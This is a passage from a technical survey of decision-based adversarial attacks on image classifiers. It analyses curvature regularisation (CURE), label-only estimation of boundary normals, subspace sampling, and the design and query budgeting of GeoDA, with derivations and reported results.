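Flatness does not bring the boundary closer, so a defender might even want a flatter one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by penalising the curvature of the loss. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The curvature of the loss at an image comes from H, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values.

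They first took trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. The curvature of the loss fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. To see why this might help, treat the loss near an image as a quadratic. Let g be its gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and c the rise in loss needed to change the label. The minimal distance is then at least

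(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this lower limit is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.73 when ν = 1 and 0.5 when ν = 4. It falls because an upward bend makes the loss reach the threshold sooner. A corresponding upper limit also falls as ν rises, and the two limits are equal when the gradient points in the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the gradient and the most curved direction were more closely aligned after the extra training, when the cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.90, compared with 0.43 before.

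Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds this penalty to the loss:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here ℓ is the loss, z is a direction made from the signs of the gradient, and h is a short step. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step. Computing it takes two backward passes through the network, while a strong attack for adversarial training takes around ten.

The CIFAR-10 tests of CURE used projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, here 8 levels out of 255 for each colour value. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked images correctly. CURE raised accuracy on them to 36.3 per cent, and adversarial training raised it to 43.7 per cent. On a larger WideResNet, accuracy was 41.4 per cent with CURE and 45.8 per cent with adversarial training. However, CURE cut ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images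 from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent.

The CURE paper also reports an attack that does not use gradients, to check that CURE had not merely hidden the gradient. The WideResNet classified 44.5 per cent of the images correctly under that attack and 41.1 per cent under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, so the gain in robustness seems to be real.

Low curvature also made simple attacks nearly as effective as elaborate ones. With changes of at most 4 levels, a one-step attack left the ordinary network with 38.0 per cent accuracy, and 20 steps reduced this to 0.2 per cent. After training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe such networks as more robust and yet "easier to fool", since one straight step works almost as well as 20. The boundary is farther away but the direction to it is easier to find, which is the white-box version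 of GeoDA's premise.

### Loss curvature and boundary curvature

CURE controls the curvature of the loss, not of the decision boundary. For example, if a linear classifier's two scores differ by F(x) = wᵀx, its decision boundary is a hyperplane and has no curvature. But the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), has a second derivative of ‖w‖²/4 along the normal at that boundary. Making every weight ten times larger multiplies this second derivative by 100 without changing any predicted label.

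Boundary curvature is still related to the curvature of the loss, which CURE measures. With two classes, replacing the score gap F with the loss in the formula for boundary curvature gives the same result, apart from the sign. But the formula uses only directions along the boundary, so it excludes any bending of the loss along the normal, and it divides by the length of the gradient, which removes the effect of scaling the weights. It also applies at a point on the boundary, whereas CURE measures the curvature of the loss at the image.

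CURE penalizes the loss's curvature in the direction given by the signs of its gradient, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report almost identical results when using the gradient itself. Near the boundary, the gradient is roughly normal to it, but boundary curvature is measured along tangent directions, so the penalty may flatten the boundary only indirectly. The researchers did find that the loss became less curved across all directions during training, which makes a flatter boundary plausible. However, their drawings of flatter boundaries come from networks trained on adversarial examples, not with CURE.

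Sun makes the same distinction and notes that researchers usually measure the curvature of the loss or the scores because they can compute it from derivatives. Those measurements are weaker evidence about GeoDA's premise than measurements of the boundary itself.

### Does flatness cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that lower curvature makes a network more robust and is not just a by-product of adversarial training. Their method, CURE, reduces curvature directly and never trains on the loss of perturbed images, but it achieved 83 per cent of adversarial training's robustness gain on ResNet-18 and 90 per cent on the WideResNet. Curvature fell as robustness rose during training. If flatness merely accompanied robustness, reducing curvature should not have worked so well.

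This is good evidence that penalising loss curvature produces robust networks, but weaker evidence that a flat boundary causes the robustness. The bounds on the minimal distance fall as curvature rises only if the gradient g and the required rise in loss c stay fixed, and training can change both. With zero curvature, the minimal distance is c/‖g‖, so it depends heavily on both.

The alternative explanation is that moving a boundary farther from the image also tends to flatten it. If the boundary were enlarged tenfold around the image, its distance would be ten times as large and every curvature a tenth of what it was, so their product κr would not change. A robust network's boundary could therefore be much flatter than a less robust network's and still have the same shape relative to the minimal perturbation.

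A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be large. Interpolating between the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues list gives a median distance to the boundary of about 0.11 for their ordinary network and 0.84 for the robust one, a factor of seven or eight. In Sun's estimates for CIFAR-10, at distances of 1 to 2 from the image, the curvature of robust networks is roughly 3 to 15 times lower than that of the standard one (if the logarithms are natural). The two studies used different networks, and Sun measured targeted boundaries, so only the rough sizes can be compared. But distance alone could explain much of the flattening. Comparing κr rather than κ in ordinary and robust networks would be a better test.

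Other ways of making networks robust also flatten their boundaries. Sun measured networks built for randomised smoothing, which chooses a label by a vote over noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet, at distances of 30 to 40, the average log κ̂ was 3.24 for the standard network and 0.91, 0.34 and 0.20 for the smoothing networks, in order of increasing noise. This fits either explanation, since flatness may be how all these methods work, or they may all push the boundary outwards and flatten it in the process.

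Sun also warns against using curvature to measure how quickly an attack succeeds, because most attacks progress faster against non-targeted boundaries even though these are flatter.

Less curvature is not always better during training either. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varies how sharply a network's activation function bends. In adversarially trained networks, robustness peaked when the function's largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10. The pattern held for ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, and across several training methods and datasets. An activation function with no bend would make the network linear, so some curvature has to remain in that function. The effect on the decision boundary is harder to predict, because the boundary's shape depends on how the network combines the bends.

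## Estimating the direction of the boundary from labels

An attacker who knew the exact normal to the boundary could get close to the minimal perturbation with one more search, but labels give only an estimate of the normal. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, an accurate estimate takes a very large number of queries unless the attacker can guess roughly which way the normal points.

### From labels to a direction

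Rahmati and colleagues start from a boundary point x_B and estimate the normal there in five steps:

1. Draw N random displacements η₁, …, η_N. Each of the d values in a displacement comes from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale.
2. Query the image x_B + ηᵢ for each displacement.
3. Set ρᵢ = 1 if the label is wrong, and ρᵢ = −1 if it is the original label.
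4. Average the displacements with these signs: μ̄ = (1/N) Σ ρᵢηᵢ.
5. Divide the average by its length to get the estimated normal, ŵ = μ̄/‖μ̄‖.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the boundary was the line 3a + 4b = 10, with its normal along (3, 4). Suppose the attacker has found the boundary point (2, 1) and tries the displacements (1, 0), (−1, −2), (−1, 2) and (2, −1) from it. Only the second gives the original label, so the attacker reverses it to (1, 2). The four displacements now add up to (3, 3), which is 8 degrees off the true normal.

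The average points along the normal because only one component of each displacement affects the label. On a flat boundary, the label is wrong when the component along the normal is positive, and original when it is negative. After the change of sign in step 4, this component is therefore always positive, and its average is the mean absolute value of a Gaussian, √(2/π)σ ≈ 0.80σ. The other d − 1 components run along the boundary and have no effect on the label, so they are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. The expected value of μ̄ is then

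μ = √(2/π) σ w.

Rahmati and colleagues derive this result from the known formula for the mean of a Gaussian restricted to one side of a plane. The displacements have mean μ on the adversarial side and −μ on the other, so the attacker can use every query by negating the displacements in the second group.

HopSkipJump uses almost the same estimator but draws its displacements from a sphere. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) point out in *PopSkipJump* that this makes practically no difference in high dimensions, because nearly all Gaussian displacements have about the same length.

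### How large the error can be

Lemma 2 of the GeoDA paper limits the distance between the average μ̄ and its expected value μ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖μ̄ − μ‖ ≤ √(Tr(R)/N) + √(2λ_max log(1/δ)/N).

R is the covariance matrix of the displacements after the change of sign. Its trace, Tr(R), is the sum of their variances over all d directions, and λ_max is the largest variance in any single direction. If σ = 1, the variance is 1 in each direction along the boundary and 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 along the normal. Tr(R) is therefore almost exactly d, and λ_max is 1. (Rahmati and colleagues' proof implies that λ_max is at most 0.36, because it takes a negative number as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is zero. The slip has little effect, since the first term is far larger than the second.)

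For a 224 × 224 colour image, 1,000 queries and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 12.3 and 0.08. The vector μ, which the attacker wants to estimate, has a length of only 0.80, so the lemma's limit on the error is 15 times that length. The limit falls below 0.80 only after about 240,000 queries. With fewer queries, the lemma does not rule out an estimate that points away from the adversarial region.

The estimate is much better than the lemma's bound suggests, because the lemma limits the length of the error but not its direction. All but one of the d directions run along the boundary, so nearly all of the error does too. This error tilts the estimate away from the normal but rarely reverses it.

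### The expected angle on a flat boundary

We can calculate the typical tilt directly. With σ = 1, the average μ̄ has a component of about √(2/π) along the normal. Along the boundary, it has d − 1 random components, each of typical size 1/√N, and their combined length is about √(d/N). The cosine of the angle between ŵ and the true normal is therefore about

cos(ŵ, w) ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2N)).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a more general version that replaces πd/(2N) with (d − 1)/(Nα²). Here α is the average of the label (1 or −1) times the normal component of the displacement, measured in units of σ. On a flat boundary with reliable labels, α = √(2/π), and the two formulas agree.

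On a flat boundary at distance r, a straight search from the image along ŵ crosses at r divided by this cosine. For d = 150,528, the formula gives:

| Queries N | Cosine | Angle from the normal | Distance to the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 89° | 49r |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 86° | 15r |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 78° | 5.0r |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 57° | 1.8r |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 26° | 1.1r |

An estimate from 1,000 queries is almost perpendicular to the true normal, but it is still far more useful than a random direction, which typically crosses the boundary at a distance of 388r. While the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal is small, the distance to the boundary along the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving the distance takes four times as many queries.

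These figures are for a perfectly flat boundary. Rahmati and colleagues credit low curvature with greatly reducing the number of queries. Flatness ensures that all the labels around x_B refer to the same plane, but the attacker still needs many queries to estimate that plane's normal in d dimensions. Reza and colleagues, who use the same estimator, attribute its errors to both the limited number of queries and the curvature of the boundary. At realistic budgets, having too few queries can cause a very large error even when the boundary is flat.

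Sun measured smaller angles on CIFAR-10, 38 to 48 degrees within the search plane, partly because the images have fewer dimensions. Any part of the true normal outside that plane adds to the error, so the full angle must be larger.

#### Unreliable labels

Some classifiers occasionally return random labels, by accident or as a defence. If each label has a 5 per cent chance of indicating the wrong side of the boundary, α is multiplied by 0.9, and the attacker needs about 23 per cent more queries for the same accuracy. The estimator is therefore fairly tolerant of errors.

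The binary search that finds x_B is sensitive to wrong labels, because one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half of the interval. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5 per cent of the labels on a handwritten-digit classifier, HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022. Their own attack, PopSkipJump, uses a search that allows for wrong answers and measures how noisy the labels are. The attack then uses the cosine formula to choose the number of queries. Its median perturbation stayed at 0.006 with 10 per cent of labels changed.

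### Where mean curvature comes in

A curved boundary departs from its tangent plane by half the curvature times the square of the sideways distance. A random displacement goes sideways in d − 1 directions at once, by about σ in each. The departures add up to an average of σ²(d − 1)H/2, where H is the mean curvature. The displacement's component along the normal is only about σ, so in units of the noise scale, the curvature shifts the boundary by

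s = σ(d − 1)H/2.

When queries are drawn from a Gaussian centred on a flat boundary, half of them return a wrong label. If the centre moves s standard deviations off the boundary, the fraction of wrong labels becomes the share of the Gaussian on the far side of the boundary from the image. For queries centred on a curved boundary, the fraction is more than half if the boundary curves around the image and less than half if it bulges towards the image.

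Suppose the image is inside a sphere of radius 1,250, one unit from its surface. This boundary has κr = 0.0008, about the upper limit that Fawzi and colleagues' experiments on random subspaces gave for two ImageNet networks. The boundary looks flat from one unit away. But with σ = 0.03, a typical displacement is 11.6 units long, and over that distance the sphere curves away from its tangent plane by 0.054, or 1.8 times the noise scale. The classifier then gives the wrong label to about 96 per cent of the perturbed images. The figure is 73 per cent with σ = 0.01 and 52 per cent with σ = 0.001.

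GeoDA's premise of a small *mean* curvature matters here, because a few sharply curved directions have little effect on the labels. For example, if ten principal curvatures equal 1, ten equal −1 and the rest are zero, the mean is zero. At σ = 0.01, the boundary's position then varies from query to query by only about 0.03 noise units. The sphere has a curvature of only 0.0008 in every direction, but this shifts the boundary by 0.6 units because the effects of 150,527 small curvatures add up. Individual curvatures affect the attack later, when the attacker searches for the next boundary point.

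#### A bend weakens the signal without turning it

If the boundary bends like a parabola in every direction, it is symmetric about the normal, so reversing the sideways part of a displacement does not change its label. The original and reversed displacements are equally likely, so their sideways parts cancel in the expected average. The expected average therefore still points exactly along the normal at x_B, though it is shorter.

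A shift of s multiplies its length by about exp(−s²/2). If 80 per cent of the labels are wrong, s = 0.84 and the factor is 0.70, so the attacker needs about twice as many queries for the same accuracy. At 96 per cent, the factor is about 0.2, and the attacker needs about 25 times as many.

Chen and colleagues recover part of this loss by subtracting the average label from each label before multiplying by the displacement. The displacements have mean zero, so the expected direction stays the same, but the random error shrinks when one label dominates. With an 80:20 split, the error falls by a fifth, and the attacker needs only about 1.3 times as many queries as with an even split.

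To turn the expected average, the boundary has to bend differently on opposite sides of x_B. This can happen near a junction between two rival classes. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers such cases, provided that the gradient of the score gap S changes gradually. If the displacements have length δ, the cosine of the angle between the expected average and the normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²).

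L limits how quickly the gradient of S can change, and L/‖∇S‖ is at least as large as any principal curvature at x_B. Chen and colleagues make δ proportional to 1/d to cancel the factor d². If D is the attacker's current distance from the image and δ = D/d, the lower bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(LD/‖∇S‖)². This is 0.989 when LD/‖∇S‖ = 0.1, but it guarantees nothing once the ratio reaches about 0.94. The theorem describes the average over unlimited queries, so an estimate from a finite number of queries also has random error.

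#### Choosing the noise scale

Curvature is a reason to keep the noise scale σ small, but σ can be too small. Binary search ends at a point slightly on the adversarial side of the boundary. If the displacements are much shorter than the distance from that point to the boundary, none of them crosses it, and all the labels are the same.

Rahmati and colleagues illustrate both problems by querying 1,000 noisy copies of one boundary point at different noise scales σ. None of the copies had the original label when σ was very small, because the point was not exactly on the boundary, or when σ was very large, because the noise had changed the images too much. They choose a value between these extremes at which the two labels are about equally common.

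The calculation above gives the same pattern for a boundary that curves around the image. If the gap is Δ, the total shift is

s = Δ/σ + σ(d − 1)H/2,

which is large at both extremes. It is smallest at σ = √(2Δ/((d − 1)H)). For the sphere of radius 1,250 and a gap of 0.0001, the best noise scale is about 0.0013, and 56 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the boundary bulged towards the image, the two terms would have opposite signs, and the original label would become more common as σ grew. The results of Rahmati and colleagues fit a boundary that curves around the image, but they come from a single point, and very noisy images lie far outside the range where a simple parabola describes the boundary.

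Chen and colleagues make the displacements √d times as long as the final interval of the binary search, instead of measuring the split. The normal component of a random displacement is about 1/√d of its length, so this component is about as long as the interval. The gap is then at most about one noise unit. At a distance of 10 from the image, the displacements change each pixel value by less than a millionth, and the curvature of the sphere in the example would have no noticeable effect.

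Such small changes are lost in an ordinary image file, which stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *QEBA* when they attacked two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure. They round each image before sending it, and average the displacements that remain after rounding instead of the ones they drew. This corrects the average but cannot restore a displacement that rounding has removed, so the noise has to be large enough to change some of the stored levels.

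### Sampling fewer directions

The cosine depends on d/N, so an attacker who cannot increase N can try to reduce d by drawing displacements only from an m-dimensional subspace. If the normal lies inside this subspace, m replaces d in the formula. With m = 5,600, about 1/27 of the full dimension, 1,000 queries give a cosine of 0.32 instead of 0.065. The angle falls from 86 to 71 degrees, and the crossing distance falls from 15r to 3.1r.

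A real normal lies only partly inside the subspace. Let ρ be the length of its projection onto the subspace, as a fraction of its full length. On a flat boundary, the labels depend only on this projection, so the attacker estimates its direction as accurately as before but learns nothing about the rest. The cosine with the full normal becomes

cos(ŵ, w) ≈ ρ/√(1 + πm/(2N)).

When N is small, using the subspace multiplies the cosine by about ρ√(d/m). A random subspace has ρ ≈ √(m/d), so this factor is about 1 and the cosine does not improve. To improve it, the attacker needs a subspace that contains more of the normal than a random subspace of the same dimension would.

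#### Which subspaces help

Li and colleagues built QEBA by adding subspaces to HopSkipJump. They tried three, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number:

- **Spatial.** They draw a random 56 × 56 colour image and enlarge it smoothly to 224 × 224. The gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so a smooth pattern can match much of it.
- **Low-frequency.** The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. They combine only the patterns with the longest waves.
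- **Principal components.** They compute gradients on 280,000 images with five other networks, then keep the 9,408 directions that account for most of the variation. This requires access to those networks, but not to the target.

They report ρ = 0.5 for a subspace of this size, while a random subspace of the same size would have ρ = 0.25. With ρ = 0.5, the formula predicts that the subspace doubles the cosine, from 0.021 to about 0.041 with 100 queries. Li and colleagues report an increase from 0.02 to about 0.06, but their theorem gives an upper bound of 0.052 for these values, so a twofold increase is more plausible than a threefold one.

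They tested the attacks, all of them targeted, on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the mean squared change per colour value fell to 0.001 or below, equivalent to about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Spatial | Low-frequency | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
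| 20,000 | 84 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

QEBA with 10,000 queries does nearly as well as HopSkipJump with 20,000, so the subspaces save a little less than half the queries. Doubling the cosine should in theory save three quarters, so some of the gain is lost elsewhere in the attack. The principal components do no better than the two simpler subspaces, even though finding them requires other networks. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 images may be too few to find the best directions in such a large space.

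Rahmati and colleagues also use low-frequency DCT patterns in GeoDA, which shortened their ℓ2 perturbations by about 27 per cent. They attacked a ResNet-50 with non-targeted attacks and found these median distances:

| Queries | ℓ2, all directions | ℓ2, low-frequency subspace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 5% |

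#### What the subspace leaves out

More queries cannot recover the part of the normal outside the subspace. Rahmati and colleagues note that the average determines w if the covariance matrix of the displacements has full rank, meaning that the displacements can point in every direction. Displacements from a subspace do not meet this condition. The cosine cannot exceed ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 the estimate stays at least 60 degrees from the normal, and a straight search reaches a flat boundary at a distance of 2r or more.

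With enough queries, sampling all directions works better than sampling only the subspace. With Li and colleagues' values of ρ = 0.5 and m = 9,408, this happens at about 59,000 queries for a single estimate. The shrinking gain in GeoDA's ℓ2 results is consistent with such a ceiling, but Rahmati and colleagues do not give the size of their subspace or its ρ, so we cannot test this explanation. The gain does not shrink in their ℓ∞ results, where the subspace reduced the median perturbation by 58 per cent at 1,000 queries and by 67 per cent at 20,000.

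A subspace that contains little of the normal also makes the attack more sensitive to an inexact boundary point. The displacements reach ρσ along the normal instead of σ, so the same gap Δ shifts the boundary by Δ/(ρσ) noise units instead of Δ/σ, which is twice as far when ρ = 0.5.

### Borrowing a direction from another model

Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, which suggests that their normals are partly aligned. Rahmati and colleagues use this by running DeepFool on a ResNet-34 that they can fully access. It gives them a direction g, a unit vector, which they use as a guess at the ResNet-50's normal. They then draw displacements with the covariance matrix

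Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and β lies between 0 and 1. When β = 1, the noise is the same in every direction. As β falls, the displacements keep their size along g but shrink in all other directions. Apart from its length, the expected average becomes

μ = βw + (1 − β)(gᵀw)g,

so the estimate leans towards g in proportion to how well g matches the true normal.

A bad guess does little harm to this method's estimate. If g is perpendicular to the normal, the labels do not depend on the displacement along g, and that component averages out. The expected average still points along w, and unless β is almost zero, the random error along g is negligible compared with the error in the other directions. The guess can even have the wrong sign, because the labels determine the sign of the component along g. A subspace, by contrast, permanently excludes every direction outside it.

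A good guess g improves the estimate substantially only if β is very small. Suppose g has a cosine of 0.2 with the true normal, and the attacker uses 1,000 queries on a flat boundary. With β = 0.5, the cosine of the estimate rises only from 0.065 to 0.066, because the noise in the other 150,527 directions still outweighs the signal. With β = 0.001, it reaches 0.18. Using g alone would be slightly better, at 0.2, but an attacker who sees only labels does not know in advance how good the guess is.

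Rahmati and colleagues report that the transferred direction improved the estimate significantly, but they show the gain only in a graph. They also suggest using the attack's own earlier estimates in the same way, either as g or in a weighted average with the new estimate. If the boundary were flat, all the queries could contribute to one estimate because the normal would be the same at every point. Older estimates on a curved boundary describe a different normal, and Rahmati and colleagues recommend giving more weight to recent ones.

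## GeoDA: turning the estimated normal into a small perturbation

Rahmati and colleagues designed GeoDA (Geometric Decision-based Attack) to turn an estimated normal into a small non-targeted perturbation. The attacker treats the decision boundary as a hyperplane, computes the shortest path to it, and then queries the model to find where the real boundary lies in that direction.

### The loop

The attacker starts with the original image x, a query budget and a number of rounds, T. Binary search gives a first boundary point, x₀. Each round t then has four steps:

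1. Estimate the normal, ŵ, at the current boundary point from Nₜ queries.
2. Turn ŵ into a search direction v. For the ℓ2 norm, v is ŵ itself.
3. Return to the original image and search along v for the shortest distance, r̂, at which the label changes.
4. Take x + r̂v as the new boundary point.

The old boundary point only determines where the attacker samples. Each round's perturbation starts from the original image, so a poor direction in one round does not become part of the next perturbation.

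Step 3 is another binary search and takes few queries. The GeoDA implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, stops by default when the remaining interval has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Starting from an interval of length 10, this takes seven queries. If the line crosses the boundary several times, binary search may find a later crossing instead of the first.

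Repeating the loop doesn't help on a flat boundary, because the normal is the same at every boundary point. The formula for the expected angle puts the crossing at 5.0r if all 10,000 queries are used in a single batch. If they are split into ten batches of 1,000, each batch gives a crossing at 15r, and averaging the ten estimates of the normal only matches the single batch's 5.0r.

The normal to a curved boundary changes from point to point, so a second round helps even when the attacker knows each normal exactly, as in the earlier example of a sphere around the image.

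Later attacks kept some of these steps and replaced others. Reza and colleagues changed step 3 to search along a half circle instead of a straight line. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) contrasts GeoDA with SurFree, which also relies on a flat boundary but never estimates its normal. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker adds the Gaussian displacements to a compact code that another network turns into an image, but still averages them according to their labels.

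### The best direction for each norm

The smallest perturbation that reaches a plane depends on the norm used to measure it. Changing component i by vᵢ brings the image wᵢvᵢ closer to crossing the plane, where wᵢ is the component's weight. For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker should change every component by the same amount. For the ℓ1 norm, the attacker should change only the component with the largest weight. For the ℓ2 norm, the best changes are proportional to the weights.

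Hölder's inequality covers all these cases. Let b = wᵀ(x_B − x), where x_B is the known boundary point and w points into the adversarial region. A perturbation v reaches the plane when wᵀv = b. For any p greater than 1, let q = p/(p − 1). Hölder's inequality then gives

b = wᵀv ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖v‖_p,

so no perturbation that reaches the plane can be shorter than b/‖w‖_q. The two sides are equal when each vᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and |vᵢ|^p is proportional to |wᵢ|^q. Since q/p = q − 1, the size of vᵢ must be proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1), which gives

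v = (b/‖w‖_q^q) · |w|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w).

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying two vectors component by component. In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this formula for each step and cite Hölder's inequality for it. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) derives the same minimum distance.

For the boundary 3a + 4b = 10 and an image at the origin, the results are:

| Norm | q | Best perturbation | Size |
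|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ∞ | (0, 2.5) | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 10/5 = 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | (1.43, 1.43) | 10/7 = 1.43 |

#### The printed formula

Equation 13 of the GeoDA paper gives the search direction as

v = (1/‖ŵ‖_q) ⊙ sign(ŵ).

This looks incomplete because ⊙ should join two vectors, but the expression on its left is a single number. The factor |ŵ|^(q−1) is probably missing. Without it, v points along sign(ŵ) for every norm, which is correct only for ℓ∞, where the factor equals 1.

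In the two-dimensional example, using sign(ŵ) for the ℓ2 norm would give a distance of 2.02 instead of 2. The excess would be larger in high dimensions, about 25 per cent if the components of the normal are spread like Gaussian noise. The mistake probably affects only the printed formula, because Rahmati and colleagues write out the ℓ2 update separately and use ŵ there. Their algorithm listing has the opposite error. It searches along v but then steps along ŵ, which is correct only for ℓ2.

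#### A check on the ℓ∞ results

The same reasoning lets us predict the ℓ∞ results from the ℓ2 results. If the attacker finds a crossing at ℓ2 distance D along ŵ, and the components of ŵ are spread like Gaussian noise, then a search along sign(ŵ) should reach the same plane with an ℓ∞ size of about 1.25D/√d. The table shows the predictions from the median ℓ2 distances that Rahmati and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, alongside their ℓ∞ results.

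| Queries | All directions: predicted | All directions: reported | Subspace: predicted | Subspace: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The predictions fit the low-frequency subspace well. When the attacker samples all directions, the reported perturbations are 1.4 to 2.6 times the predicted size, and the gap widens with the query budget. This helps narrow down why, in the previous section, the subspace's advantage faded with more queries for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞. The subspace attack performs about as expected in both norms, which leaves the weak ℓ∞ attack in the full space unexplained.

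With 20,000 queries, the subspace attack changes each colour value by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

### Changing only a few values

The best ℓ1 perturbation changes a single component, but a colour value can only move between its minimum and maximum, so changing one value is rarely enough to change the label. In the example, suppose neither coordinate may exceed 2. Raising b to 2 supplies 8 of the 10 units needed, and raising a by 0.67 supplies the rest, for an ℓ1 size of 2.67.

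Sparse GeoDA runs the ℓ2 attack to get a boundary point and an estimated normal ŵ, then ranks the colour values by the size of their components in ŵ. It pushes the top k values to their limits, each in the direction given by the sign of its component, and uses binary search to find the smallest k for which the image reaches the estimated plane. The search tests each k against the plane's equation, so it needs no queries to the classifier.

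Ranking by |ŵᵢ| suits the ℓ1 norm because each unit of change then moves the image as far as possible towards the plane. It does not always minimise the number of changed values. A value with a large component may already be close to its limit, so changing it achieves little. To change fewer values, it would be better to rank by |ŵᵢ| times the distance each value can move before reaching its limit.

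Rahmati and colleagues compared sparse GeoDA with SparseFool (2018), a white-box attack also based on the low mean curvature of boundaries. The last column gives the median percentage as a number of colour values, out of 150,528.

| Attack | Queries | Images misclassified | Median share of values changed | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.44% | 4.29% | 6,500 |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.25% | 3.04% | 4,600 |
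| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.17% | 2.36% | 3,600 |
| SparseFool | full access | 100% | 0.23% | 350 |

With 2,000 queries, sparse GeoDA changes about 13 times as many values as SparseFool and fails on nearly one image in ten. Increasing the number of queries to 10,000 reduces the number of changed values by about a fifth but raises the success rate by less than one percentage point.

The failures probably come from relying on the plane too far from where the attacker estimated it. If 4,576 values move by half their range on average, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at least 34. The ℓ2 attack's boundary point is usually much closer, with a median distance of 11.76 after 1,000 queries. A slight tilt in the plane or bend in the boundary matters more over the longer distance, and sparse GeoDA never corrects the plane because it runs for only one round.

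Rahmati and colleagues partly compensate by moving the plane outwards, so that it passes through x_B + ζ(x_B − x) instead of x_B, where ζ ≥ 0. A larger ζ makes the attacker change more values, so the perturbation is less sparse but more likely to move the image across the real boundary.

### How many queries to spend in each round

GeoDA uses more queries in later rounds. Early in the attack, the boundary point is far from the best one, so even a rough estimate of the normal can improve it greatly. An error in the last round directly affects the final perturbation.

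Rahmati and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. They limit the error in distance from round i to γrᵢ/√Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of queries, rᵢ is the distance that the exact normal would give, and γ depends mainly on the dimension. Each later round multiplies that error by λ, the fraction of the excess distance that remains after a round. After T rounds, the total error is at most

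e = γ Σ λ^(T−i) rᵢ/√Nᵢ.

The attacker wants to minimise e for a fixed total number of queries. One extra query in round i reduces the error by an amount proportional to λ^(−i) rᵢ/Nᵢ^(3/2). At the best split, this benefit must be the same in every round, since otherwise the attacker could gain by moving a query from one round to another. If rᵢ hardly changes between rounds, each batch should therefore be larger than the previous one by a factor of

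Nₜ₊₁/Nₜ = λ^(−2/3).

Rahmati and colleagues use λ = 0.6, so each batch is about 1.41 times as large as the one before. They aim for 70 queries in the first round, because the first batch could become too small if there were many rounds. The budget then determines the number of rounds:

| Budget | Rounds calculated | Rounds reported | Queries in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 6 | 330 (33%) |
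| 5,000 | 10.0 | 10 | 1,490 (30%) |
| 20,000 | 14.0 | 14 | 5,820 (29%) |

With 1,000 queries, rounding the number of rounds up to six gives batches of about 60, 85, 119, 168, 236 and 332. A larger budget adds rounds to nearly the same series. The queries within a batch don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them all at once and wait for results only between rounds.

By the paper's bound, growing batches help more when there are many rounds. For a fixed number of rounds and constant rᵢ, the growing schedule's error limit is 10 per cent lower than that of equal batches over six rounds, and 32 per cent lower over 14.

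The optimisation does not determine the number of rounds. The limit e is smallest with a single round, because all the queries then go into one estimate. More rounds help only by reducing the error from the boundary's curvature. In Rahmati and colleagues' analysis, T rounds multiply the initial excess distance by λ^T, which is about 0.05 for six rounds and 0.0008 for 14 if λ = 0.6. Their choice of 70 queries for the first round sets the balance between the estimation error and the curvature error.

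#### Where λ comes from

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 by running the attack on 10 images outside the test set of 350, rather than deriving it from their convergence theorem. The formula for λ in the theorem's proof never exceeds about 0.09, whatever the curvature. At 0.09, each round would use about five times as many queries as the one before, and the last round of a long attack would use about 80 per cent of the total.

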